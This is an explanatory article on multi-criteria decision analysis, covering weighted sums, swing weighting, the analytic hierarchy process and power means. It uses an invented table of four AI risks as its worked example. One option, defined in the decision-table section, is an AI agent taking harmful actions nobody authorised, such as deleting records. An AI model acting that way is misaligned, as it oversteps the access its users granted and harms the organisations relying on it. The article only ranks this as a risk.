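# Multi-criteria decision analysis for ranking AI risks and interventions

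## Ranking AI risks and interventions on several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. It developed within operational research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and decisions. Public bodies use it for choices such as the route of a road, where money, safety and damage to the landscape all matter but have no common unit. The same methods can rank risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The options are kinds of harm, and the criteria might be how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

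Experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), and few organisations could run a serious programme against each of them. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and is now revising, argues that no organisation can eliminate every incident and failure, and that trying to is likely to waste scarce resources. NIST advises giving the highest risks the most urgent and thorough treatment. An organisation that declines to rank risks still sets priorities when it spends its budget, perhaps based on recent news.

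The obvious criterion for ranking is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the damage. NIST defines risk in roughly this way, as a composite of probability and magnitude. If analysts could state every harm in dollars and estimate its probability reasonably well, they could rank mostly by that single figure and would have little need for MCDA.

AI risks can rarely be ranked by expected harm alone, partly because they cause different kinds of harm. Fraud losses can be measured in money, but money captures only part of the damage to people's rights and careers when a hiring system rejects qualified applicants because of their sex or ethnicity. An attack that kills thousands causes yet another kind of harm. Some probabilities are also harder to estimate, since fraud leaves a record of past cases and an event that has never happened leaves none. Expected harm also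 omits some things that decision-makers care about, such as whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can reverse a death, so a person might reasonably worry more about the death even if the two expected losses were equal. According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), mixed criteria like these and stakeholders with different views are the usual reasons for using MCDA.

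### The decision table

Nearly every method starts from a table of options and criteria. The table below lists four AI risks and serves as the running example. Its numbers are invented to show how the methods work and are not estimates of the real risks.

| Option | Likelihood (weight 0.4) | Severity (weight 0.4) | Irreversibility (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 90 | 40 | 20 |
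| B. An AI agent taking harmful unauthorised actions | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C. AI help with a mass-casualty weapon | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| D. A biased hiring system | 70 | 45 | 30 |

In A, criminals use AI to imitate a person's voice and phone a relative or colleague to ask for money. In B, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks by itself with access to tools such as email or a company's files, does damage that nobody authorised, such as deleting records. In C, an AI model gives someone the knowledge they were missing for a weapon that can kill large numbers of people. In D, software that screens job applicants unfairly disadvantages some group.

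Each row is an option to be ranked, and each column is a criterion for comparing the options. Each cell holds a score, here from 0 to 100, and a higher score means greater concern. A likelihood score of 90 is a position on this scale of concern, not a probability of 90 per cent. Somebody had to choose the curve, called a value function, that converts a probability or a vaguer judgement into a score.

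The criteria also need definitions precise enough that two people would score the same thing. Here, severity means the amount of harm if the event happens, and irreversibility means how hard that harm would be to undo. Someone who raises a severity score because the harm is permanent counts permanence twice, which would inflate C's score the most.

The weights set how much a change on one criterion counts against a change on another. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in a simple weighted sum, ten extra points of likelihood count for as much as ten of severity or twenty of irreversibility. The Government Analysis Function wants different roles for the people who supply scores and weights. Evidence, or failing that the opinion of subject experts, should settle how each option performs, while the people responsible for the decision supply the preferences behind the weights. The roles differ because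 a likelihood score is a claim about the world and can be wrong, whereas a weight reflects what the organisation cares about. A manager who wants a bigger budget for hiring audits should not also score D.

An aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that combines each risk's three scores to produce one overall order. If one option scores at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, any sensible rule should rank it higher. Analysts call this dominance. In the example, no risk dominates another, because the order on likelihood is A, D, B, C, while the order on both severity and irreversibility is the exact reverse, C, B, D, A. Any overall ranking of these four risks therefore depends on the rule and the weights as much as on the scores.

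The best-known rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It lets a high score on one criterion compensate for a low score on another. Nonlinear rules, in which the effect of one score depends on its own level or on the level of the others, can allow less compensation or more. Choosing between these rules requires a judgment about whether a likelihood of 10 should be able to offset a severity of 100, and careful people will judge C differently.

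Most writing on MCDA is about choosing between things people want, such as job candidates or building sites, so it uses the word "best" for the top option. In a table of risks, the top option is the most worrying one.

### Ranking risks and ranking interventions

The four options above are risks, meaning states of the world that may come about. An intervention is an action meant to reduce one or more risks. The order in which to fund interventions does not follow from the ranking of risks, because it also depends on what each intervention costs and what effects it has.

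A company that buys AI services but does not build them might judge C the gravest of the four risks, yet be able to do almost nothing about it. It might rank fraud (A) lower, but a rule that staff must call back on a known number before moving money costs very little and could prevent much of the loss, so it may make sense to spend on A first. One intervention can also affect several risks. A full log of what the company's AI systems do could help with both B and D, and some measures might lower one risk while raising another.

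A table of interventions therefore needs other columns, such as how far each action reduces each risk, how soon it works and what side effects it has. The Government Analysis Function keeps cost out of the scoring and weighting. Analysts first work out an overall benefit for each option, then compare that benefit with the cost. Methods that only rank the options cannot be used for this, because a ranking does not show how much more it is worth paying for the second-placed intervention than for the fifth. For spending decisions, the British government allows MCDA only for the long list and uses cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

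Interventions can also be combined, so the task is to choose a portfolio. For example, one intervention might have a benefit of 60 and use the whole budget, while two others each have a benefit of 40 and use half the budget. The first ranks highest by benefit, but the other two together provide 80 if their effects add up. They may not add up if both interventions work against the same part of the same risk. A ranked list of single interventions doesn't show such overlaps.

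Ranking risks is connected to ranking interventions because how severe a risk looks depends on which safeguards the scorer assumes. For this reason, Saeri and colleagues asked for separate ratings with and without new mitigations. NIST uses the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after treatment. The scores in the running example are for the risks before any new intervention.

### Choosing, sorting, ranking and describing

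A ranked list is only one of the things an organisation might want from such a table. The French operational researcher Bernard Roy, a founder of the field in Europe, distinguished four tasks by the result each should produce, and defined them in *Problematics as Guides in Decision Aiding* (1996). Choice narrows the options to as small a set as possible, so that the decision-maker can eventually pick one. Sorting assigns each option to a predefined category, with norms that govern what will happen to the options in it. Ranking places options in classes of equals and orders the classes, completely or partially. Description only sets out the options and their consequences in suitable terms.

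All four tasks make sense for the risks in the example. A director who can fund only one new team faces a choice. A committee whose rules provide for "stop", "fix within a year" and "keep watching" needs to sort the risks into those categories. The compiler of an annual risk register probably wants a ranking. A board new to the subject may benefit most from a well-explained table with no overall result.

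Ranking compares options with one another, while sorting measures each against a standard, and confusing the two can do real damage. A ranking always puts something first, even if every item is trivial, and something last, even if every item is intolerable. NIST in effect asks for both ranking and sorting. It advises treating the highest risks most urgently, which requires a ranking. It also says that development and deployment should cease when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the risk is under sufficient control. This requires a threshold, which a risk ranked third could still cross. NIST does not supply the threshold, because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear.

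A full ranking can also be unnecessary. Roy's early work contrasted a competitive examination, in which every candidate must be ranked, with a firm considering dozens of possible new products. The firm wants to discard as many as it justifiably can and then study the rest closely, because studying the whole list closely would cost too much. Many organisations that ask for a ranking of AI risks are arguably in the firm's position. If they have money to investigate two risks in depth, they need to know which two, but the order of the seventeenth and eighteenth hardly matters. Organisations can also combine tasks, for example by sorting the risks first and then ranking only those in the top category.

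*Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025), a survey of the field, lists choosing, ordered classification and ranking as the usual ways to state a problem. The list no longer includes description, though description fits Roy's view that the analyst's role is to aid a decision, not make it.

### Where the methods came from

In *Short MCDM History*, Steuer and Zionts trace the idea of multi-criteria decision analysis back to Benjamin Franklin, who allegedly listed the arguments for a decision on one side of a sheet of paper and those against on the other. He then struck out arguments of equal importance until only one side had any left. His method already allowed compensation, since a reason on one side could cancel a reason on the other. Three lines of work have shaped the modern methods.

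The American approach tries to find out what a person values. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa began developing it around 1970 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard, and finished their work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975) was the manuscript of a book published the following year, which became the standard text. A later edition, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1993), centers on a "confused decision maker" who wants to choose responsibly and needs a systematic way to examine his own feelings. An analyst asks this person about trade-offs and uses the answers to build a value function if the outcomes are certain, or a utility function if they are uncertain. The resulting recommendation applies only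 to someone who accepts those answers.

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s. According to the prize citation in *Dr. Thomas L. Saaty* (INFORMS, the American society for operations research), AHP drew on his earlier work at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and he thought existing techniques were weak in both their mathematics and their relevance to real decisions. AHP breaks a decision into a hierarchy of smaller parts. People compare the parts two at a time, stating how much more important one is than the other, and a calculation turns those comparisons into weights.

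*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005), which is partly Roy's account of his own work, traces the French line of methods to dissatisfaction with the weighted sum. In 1965 the consultancy SEMA was helping firms select new activities with a method that relied on weighted sums. Its engineers noticed serious drawbacks in the method and consulted Roy, who devised a replacement named ELECTRE.

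The published version, Roy's *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples* (1968), reproduces the list of 49 criteria for judging a new activity, including export prospects, seasonal variation and how hard the product would be for competitors to copy. Most of the criteria could only be rated on a five-step scale from bad to very good, which an analyst could code as −2 to 2. Roy cautioned that the steps on such a scale need not be equally far apart. The scale is ordinal, meaning its numbers give only an order, but adding up the codes treats the gaps as equal.

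ELECTRE instead compares options in pairs, an approach that became known as outranking. One option counts as at least as good as another if enough criteria support that judgment and none of the rest opposes it too strongly. Some pairs may remain incomparable. According to Figueira and colleagues, one later version grew out of ranking magazines for an advertising plan, and another drew on work for a bank that had to accept or refuse firms' credit requests.

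AHP is by far the best known of these methods. Danielson (2026), in *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, compared methods on six measures of visibility and use, including academic publications and real applications in industry and government, and AHP came first on all six. ELECTRE is respected academically but has a narrower, more regional following. Danielson states that the comparison measures popularity, not quality, and suspects that branding and familiarity partly explain the result.

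## Scores, weights and the weighted sum

Someone has to choose the criteria, score the options and set the weights before a decision table can be added up. A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the ranking, and checking the final arithmetic will not reveal it.

### Choosing the criteria

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, a textbook chapter on weighted-sum methods, says that criteria should distinguish between the options, cover everything the decision-makers care about, be few and not duplicate one another. These requirements conflict. For example, if a committee adds "number of people affected" to a table that already has a severity column in order to make the list more complete, it counts part of the same harm twice.

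Cummings and Kuzma (2017), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, scored applications of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes. The applications were still in early development and there was little data on their risks, so the study relied on a policy Delphi, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and can change their minds without embarrassment. The first round, 45 interviews, supplied themes for the criteria. The second, an online survey with 34 usable responses, supplied the scores. A workshop and a shorter survey, each with 35 participants, then dealt with how to govern the technology.

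The survey had eight criteria: hazard to human health, hazard to the environment, unmanageability, irreversibility, likelihood of commercial development within 15 years, lack of benefit to health, lack of benefit to the environment, and public concern. Experts scored each from 0 to 9 and stated how confident they were in each answer. Cummings and Kuzma averaged the eight scores, which amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights.

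The panel scored four applications. De-extinction would bring back the passenger pigeon, engineered plant microbes would supply crops with nitrogen, and biomining would use engineered bacteria to extract metals from the ground. Cyberplasm is a proposed microscopic robot with parts from bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. The last column below was recalculated from the published averages.

| Application | Unmanageability | Irreversibility | Commercial development | Mean of all eight | Mean without commercial development |
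|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-extinction | 6.34 | 4.83 | 2.77 | 5.44 | 5.82 |
| Plant microbes | 5.66 | 4.77 | 6.37 | 5.03 | 4.84 |
| Biomining | 4.63 | 4.23 | 5.34 | 4.79 | 4.71 |
| Cyberplasm | 5.17 | 3.71 | 2.37 | 4.54 | 4.85 |

Cummings and Kuzma had sorted the cases in advance by how familiar and how controllable they seemed. The two they had classed as uncontrollable, de-extinction (which ranked first) and plant microbes, scored highest for both risk and uncertainty. A conventional assessment of health and environmental hazards might have missed this, so there is a good case for scoring manageability and reversibility as separate criteria.

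The rest of the order is fragile. Cyberplasm came last, and Cummings and Kuzma suggest that this is partly because it is very unlikely to reach the market. Without that criterion it moves up to second place, though by only a hundredth of a point. The scores may also count some things twice, since unmanageable hazards are often irreversible and public concern may partly repeat the hazards already scored. The experts also disagreed considerably, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.2 points on the eight criteria. The panel was self-selected, with more bioengineers and molecular biologists than ecologists and toxicologists. Cummings and Kuzma propose the scheme as a screening tool for deciding where to gather more information, and urge caution in using the scores for current decisions.

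### From measurements to scores

Once analysts have chosen the criteria, they score each option on each one. If a criterion has a natural unit, they can draw a value function by bisection, which means repeatedly finding midpoints.

Suppose a company scores the severity of a fraud by the money lost, with no loss scoring 0 and a loss of $10 million scoring 100. The analyst asks the finance director to name a loss *x* such that going from zero to *x* adds as much concern as going from *x* to $10 million. She says $3 million, so $3 million scores 50. The analyst then asks the same question about each half of the range. The director answers $1 million for the lower half, which scores 25, and $6 million for the upper half, which scores 75. A curve through these points is the director's value function.

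On a straight line, a loss of $3 million would have scored only 30. The director's curve rises steeply at first, perhaps because even a modest fraud would bring an inquiry and drive customers away. A smaller firm that would go bankrupt at $8 million might put its midpoint at $7 million. Morton gives a similar example with house prices between £120,000 and £220,000. The buyer sets her midpoint at £180,000, above the halfway price of £170,000, because she cares more about a saving when the house is expensive.

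The Government Analysis Function recommends bisection because people only have to say when two changes feel equal and don't have to assign points. For something like damage to people's rights, which has no natural unit, analysts can write a description of each level and ask people to score the levels. Scoring the options directly is quicker, but it mixes up how an option performs with how much people care about that performance. If a committee gives the biased hiring system 45 for severity, an outsider cannot tell whether the members expected little harm or expected a lot but did not much mind.

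### Swing weights

The scores on different criteria are still in different units, and the weights have to convert them to a common one. Morton considers it meaningless to set weights by asking people how important each criterion is, even though people readily answer. Nobody can say whether money matters more than lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of safety, which people tend to weight heavily because it sounds important, even when the options barely differ in safety.

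Swing weighting instead bases the weights on specific changes in score. In the running example, an analyst would first describe what 0 and 100 mean on each criterion. The committee would then imagine a risk that scores 0 on all three and decide which single move from 0 to 100 would worry them most. Suppose they find the moves in likelihood and severity equally worrying and give each 100 points, but find the move in irreversibility half as worrying and give it 50. Dividing each by the total of 250 produces the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

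Trade-off weighting is another way to elicit the same judgement, and can serve as a check on swing weighting. Morton describes a buyer who prefers a small flat at £120,000 to a large one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the small flat until she no longer prefers either, at £180,000. On her value function for cost, that increase lowers her score by 50 points. The full range of size, worth 100 points on its own scale, is therefore worth 50 points on the cost scale, so size gets half the weight of cost. If her swing answers had implied very different weights, the analyst would need to revisit the judgements with her.

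### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a manager considers likelihood and severity equally important, likelihood twice as important as irreversibility, and severity four times as important as irreversibility. Each cell below shows how many times as important the row criterion is as the column criterion.

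| | Likelihood | Severity | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Severity | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Irreversibility | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If likelihood is as important as severity and twice as important as irreversibility, then severity should also be twice as important as irreversibility, not four times. AHP finds a compromise by calculating the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights *w* that satisfies *Aw* = λ*w* for the largest possible λ, where *A* is the matrix. With three criteria, multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing by the sum of the three cube roots gives the same weights. The cube roots are 1.26, 1.59 and 0.50, so the weights are 0.38 for likelihood, 0.47 for severity and 0.15 for irreversibility.

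The same calculation measures how far the answers conflict. λ equals the number of criteria *n* when the answers are perfectly consistent, and rises as they become less consistent. Here it is 3.054. The consistency index is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), or 0.027. Dividing that by 0.58, the usual figure for the average index of three-by-three matrices filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.05. By convention, a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. If the manager had called severity nine times as important as irreversibility, the ratio would have been 0.22, and the analyst should have asked for the answers again. If the manager had called it twice as important, the ratio would have been zero and the weights exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

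A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. Someone who misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time can still get a perfect result.

Two studies from Slovenia applied AHP to AI. Hržica, Debelak and Pevcin (2025), in *A Dual-Level Model of AI Readiness in the Public Sector*, asked 29 people in five municipalities to weight 13 criteria for judging whether an organisation is ready to adopt AI. The criteria were grouped into four branches: technology, organisation, environment and individual readiness. Respondents compared the branches with one another and then the criteria within each branch. Each criterion's overall weight was its weight within its branch multiplied by the branch's weight. In the first round, the answers on the four technology criteria had a consistency ratio of 0.047.

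The three criteria with the highest overall weights were voluntariness of use, social influence and the intention to use AI. All three came from the two branches with only two criteria each, while the other branches had four and five. Each branch's weight is divided among its criteria, so if every respondent had judged everything equal, a criterion in a two-member branch would have received 0.125 and one in the five-member branch only 0.05. The structure of the tree therefore probably accounts for some of the result. Hržica and colleagues also report perfect consistency in the two small branches, but inconsistency is impossible there because two criteria require only one comparison.

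In the follow-up, *Validating an AHP-based decision-support framework for AI adoption in public administration*, Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026) collected comparisons from 59 experts and combined them with a geometric mean. Every combined matrix had a consistency ratio below 0.10. This is weaker evidence of each expert's consistency than it seems, because averaging many people's answers tends to smooth out their individual contradictions. A separate panel of 25 experts judged the framework clear and useful, which supports the choice of criteria more than the particular weights.

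The more basic objection to AHP is that people can compare the importance of criteria without considering the range of outcomes on each. The Government Analysis Function notes that the unmodified method supports neither value functions nor swing weighting. A manager who calls severity four times as important as irreversibility may have no particular range of severity in mind, and the consistency ratio does not reveal this.

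### Adding up the example

With scores and weights in hand, the weighted sum is simple to calculate. For an option *a* judged on *n* criteria, the overall value is

V(*a*) = w₁v₁(*a*) + w₂v₂(*a*) + … + wₙvₙ(*a*),

where each v is the option's score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. The weights usually add up to 1, which keeps the total on the same 0-to-100 scale as the scores. For the four AI risks, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the contributions are as follows.

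| Option | From likelihood | From severity | From irreversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. AI help with a mass-casualty weapon | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 |
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 36 | 16 | 4 | 56 |
| B. An AI agent taking harmful unauthorised actions | 20 | 24 | 10 | 54 |
| D. A biased hiring system | 28 | 18 | 6 | 52 |

C ranks first even though likelihood contributes only 4 of its 64 points. The other three risks are within 4 points of one another, so small changes to the inputs can reorder them.

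### Weights as rates of exchange

One point of likelihood trades for one point of severity only on the scales the committee used for its answers, and an analyst can change that rate by rescaling one of the two criteria, without changing the weights.

The severity scores run only from 40 to 100, so someone might rescale each column to make its lowest score 0 and its highest 100. Severity's 60-point spread and the 80-point spreads in likelihood and irreversibility would all become 100 points, which stretches severity the most. If the weights stay the same, one old severity point now offsets 1.33 old likelihood points.

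| Option | Original scales | Stretched scales, same weights | Stretched scales, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 64 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| A | 56 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| B | 54 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| D | 52 | 35.8 | 38.9 |

B has overtaken A, though nobody has changed their mind about any risk or weight. To restore the original rates of exchange, the analyst must multiply each weight by the old spread of its column and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.44 for likelihood, 0.33 for severity and 0.22 for irreversibility, and A returns to second place. The weight on severity has fallen from 0.40 to 0.33 although the committee's view of severity has not changed, so the weight cannot measure how important severity is in general.

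Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking methods, shows the same effect in dollars. One candidate scores 9 on an attribute measured in thousands of dollars and has 3 years of experience. The other scores 1 and has 8 years. The dollar attribute has a weight of 2/5 and experience 3/5. Dividing each attribute's scores by the largest one makes the second candidate win by 0.644 to 0.625, but dividing them by their total makes the first win by 0.524 to 0.476. A year of experience is worth about $1,700 in the first calculation and $1,360 in the second, and the decision-maker chose neither figure.

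Analysts can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone gives a weight, and by asking for new weights if the ends move. Defining the ends independently of the options also helps, because adding an option later then doesn't stretch the scale. Asking people to keep the range in mind is less reliable, because they tend to adjust their weights too little when it changes.

### Constructed scales and split criteria

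A similar problem can arise in the middle of a scale. Many AI risk criteria have only verbal levels, such as "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic", and somebody has to assign numbers to them. If the committee had set B's severity at 66 instead of 60, B would have totalled 56.4 and passed A, even though the order of the four risks on severity would have stayed the same. Few committees could explain why "serious" should mean 60 and not 66.

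Abbas and Hupman (2023), in *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods*, studied this sensitivity with simulated decisions. They changed the numbers on the rating scales while keeping the levels in the same order, and checked whether the ranking of the options changed. Rankings were sensitive to the choice of scale except in limited cases, and more so when a decision had more criteria or options. Rankings from a long register of AI risks with many criteria are therefore especially sensitive to the scales used.

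The exceptions involve forms of dominance. One form, borrowed from the theory of gambles, compares the total weight of the criteria on which each option scores at or above a given level. The first option dominates the second if its total is at least as large at every level. No pair of risks in the running example passes this test. For example, C has more weight than A on scores of 90 or above, but A has more on scores of 40 or above.

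Rankings in the Slovenian framework also depend on how answers are converted to numbers. Pevcin and colleagues coded "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" as 0, 0.5 and 1, which assumes that "Maybe" lies exactly halfway between the other two. Of two invented organisations, one with "Maybe" on every criterion scored 0.500 and the other, with mixed answers, scored 0.519. Raising the value of "Maybe" would increase the first organisation's score more than the second's, and a large enough increase would reverse their ranking.

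People also tend to give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several items, an effect known as splitting bias. Suppose the committee gave severity 100 points, then splits it into "deaths and injuries" and "damage to rights and livelihoods". It should divide the 100 points between the two parts, but members might well give each part 80 because both sound serious. Severity then accounts for 160 of 310 points, and its weight rises from 0.40 to 0.52. If each risk keeps its old severity score on both parts, B rises to 55.2 and A falls to 52.9.

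With equal weights, every new column automatically reduces the weight of the others. In the synthetic biology scheme, benefits count for a quarter of the total because they have two of the eight columns. Weighting broad groups first, as AHP does, keeps each group's total fixed, but it makes a single criterion's weight depend on how many others share its group, as happened in the Slovenian municipalities. A sensible check is to weight the criteria both ways and ask the committee to explain any large difference.

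### When adding is legitimate

Even with careful scores and weights, a weighted sum represents someone's judgement only under certain conditions. One is that equal differences in score must represent equal differences in concern. A move from 40 to 60 on severity has to add as much concern as a move from 80 to 100, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. The Government Analysis Function warns that the zero on such scales is usually arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so a total of 60 doesn't necessarily mean twice the concern of a total of 30. Differences can still be compared this way, so C's 8-point lead over A is four times A's lead over B.

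The person must also accept full compensation, which means that no shortfall on one criterion is too large for scores on the others to make up. If C's likelihood score fell from 10 to 0, its total would drop only to 60, and it would still rank first. If a score of 0 meant that the event could not happen, the weighted sum would rank an impossible catastrophe above fraud that happens every day. Analysts can reduce this problem by letting 0 stand for a small but real probability, but some experts reject full compensation altogether.

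Compensation can also keep an all-rounder out of first place under every possible set of weights. Tofallis gives the example of a reasonable job candidate who always loses to one of two lopsided rivals. The same is true of B in the running example. The average of A's and C's scores is 50 for likelihood, 70 for severity and 60 for irreversibility, which equals or beats B's scores of 50, 60 and 50 on every criterion. At least one of A and C will therefore total at least as much as B, whatever the weights. D is in the same position against a mixture of three parts A to one part C. A committee whose top concern is unauthorised actions by AI agents could never find weights that put B alone in first place with these scores. Tofallis treats this as a defect. It is less clearly a defect when ranking risks, since a moderate score on every criterion is not obviously more alarming than an extreme score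 on one.

The central condition for using a weighted sum is preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to listen for the words "it depends". For example, if a committee member needs to know whether a harm is reversible before saying how much extra severity would offset a lower likelihood, the condition probably fails.

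With only two criteria, there is no third to hold steady, so additivity requires a different test. Morton explains one called the Reidemeister condition. Suppose two different steps in likelihood each offset the same step in severity. The two likelihood steps must then have equal value, so if one also offsets a different step in severity, the other must too. An additive formula can represent a person's preferences only if their trade-offs meet this condition everywhere on the two scales.

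When the condition fails, analysts can sometimes repair the list of criteria. Morton's example is a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the second once she has the first. Replacing both with one criterion, "places to exercise", solves the problem. The problem is harder to fix for likelihood and severity. In the weighted sum, raising severity from 40 to 100 adds 24 points whether the likelihood score is 10 or 90, yet most people would worry more about the increase if the event were likely.

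Health economists face the same difficulty when they combine the length and quality of life. A weighted sum would award points for the quality of an extra period of life even if that period had zero length and so was worth nothing. Their standard measure, the quality-adjusted life year, therefore multiplies the length of life by a factor for its quality.

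## Products, power means, minimum and maximum

The weighted sum would keep AI help with a mass-casualty weapon (C) in first place even if its likelihood score were 0 and the event could not happen. A committee that finds this absurd can change either the value functions that produce the scores or the rule that combines them.

### Curved value functions

Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, asked a fish ecologist how the number of adult nase, a freshwater fish, should count towards the health of a Swiss river. His scale ran from 0 to 2,000 fish, and he gave the first 300 half of the total value because a population needs some individuals to survive. The finance director's curve for fraud losses has a similar shape. The simulation study *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support*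 concluded that analysts need to model such curves, and modelled them with straight segments joined end to end.

A weighted sum can use curves like these. Each curve changes how much a step on its own criterion is worth, but the score it produces contributes the same amount regardless of the other scores. For example, a rise in severity from 40 to 100 adds 24 points to a risk's total. Redrawing the severity curve could change that number, but it would still be the same for a risk that is almost certain and one that cannot happen.

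### Multiplying scores

The weighted geometric mean is a nonlinear rule that raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

G(*a*) = v₁(*a*)^w₁ × v₂(*a*)^w₂ × … × vₙ(*a*)^wₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. For C this is 10^0.4 × 100^0.4 × 100^0.2, or 2.51 × 6.31 × 2.51, which comes to 39.8. The AI agent taking unauthorised actions (B) gets 53.8, the biased hiring system (D) 49.5 and voice-clone fraud (A) 48.2. C drops from first place to last. B takes the lead, although no set of weights could put it alone in first place under the sum.

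When scores are multiplied, the same rise in severity matters more for a likely event. It would add 21 points to the total for voice-clone fraud, which has a likelihood score of 90, but only 9 points if that score were 10. If the likelihood score is 0, the total is also 0, so an impossible catastrophe ranks last.

Multiplying the criteria gives a total score of zero if any one of them is zero. This makes sense for likelihood and probably for severity, but hardly for irreversibility. A harm that was certain to happen and as severe as the scale allows would score zero if someone could completely undo it.

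The power mean is a family of rules that includes both the sum and the geometric mean:

M(*a*) = (w₁v₁(*a*)^γ + w₂v₂(*a*)^γ + … + wₙvₙ(*a*)^γ)^(1/γ).

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much compensation the rule allows. At γ = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. As γ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Low scores count for more as γ falls, until only the lowest score matters in the limit at −∞. Raising γ above 1 gives high scores more influence, and in the limit at +∞ only the highest score matters. The weights have no effect at either extreme, as long as none is zero.

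| Option | Maximum | γ = 2 | γ = 1 (sum) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 | γ → 0 (geometric) | γ = −1 (harmonic) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 90 | 62.9 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 20 |
| B. Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 60 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 50 |
| C. Mass-casualty weapon | 100 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 10 |
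| D. Biased hiring system | 70 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 30 |

B's total changes little between γ = 2 and γ = −1 because its three scores all lie between 50 and 60, and so does any average of them. C's total depends heavily on γ because its scores range from 10 to 100. C leads when γ is above about 0.55, and B leads when it is lower.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power mean to the scores of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, in ten cognitive domains. Other researchers had averaged these scores to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). With equal weights, the result is 58 per cent at γ = 1 (the ordinary average), 50 per cent at γ = 0.5, 16 per cent near γ = 0 and 0 per cent at γ = −0.5. It falls so far because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati argues that a system with such a gap is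 not general, however good it is at mathematics, and that the ordinary average hides the gap.

The result of 16 is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled a zero. A zero would have made the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth. A floor ten thousand times higher would still be no more than 1 per cent of the scale, but it would have raised the result to about 40. No fact about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. An analyst who multiplies risk scores faces the same choice whenever a committee enters a zero.

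Fourati also avoids picking a single γ by averaging the results over the range from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. For the four AI risks, the same procedure gives scores of 54 for B, 50 for D, 48 for A and 41 for C. Averaging from 0 to 2 puts C back in first place with 62, so the ranking still depends on the choice of range.

A committee that wants only a ranking can replace these rules with a weighted sum by using curved value functions. The logarithm of the geometric mean is w₁ log v₁ + w₂ log v₂ + … , so a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores ranks the options exactly as the geometric mean does. Every other power mean can similarly be replaced by a sum of transformed scores. The two approaches are no longer interchangeable once bisection has fixed the value functions, because a committee that has said the steps from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 feel equally large would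 contradict itself by switching to a logarithmic curve.

The geometric and power means also depend on preferential independence, because each ranks options the same way as a sum of transformed scores. Where that condition fails, a committee needs a rule with separate terms for combinations of criteria, such as the Choquet integral.

### Rates of exchange that vary

In the weighted sum, one point of likelihood offsets one point of severity everywhere on the two scales, because the committee gave them equal weights. Under a power mean, the number of severity points that offset one point of likelihood, for small changes, is

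(w_L / w_S) × (v_S / v_L)^(1 − γ),

where L stands for likelihood and S for severity. With equal weights, the geometric mean reduces this to severity divided by likelihood. One point of likelihood is then worth 10 points of severity for C, 1.2 for B and 0.44 for A.

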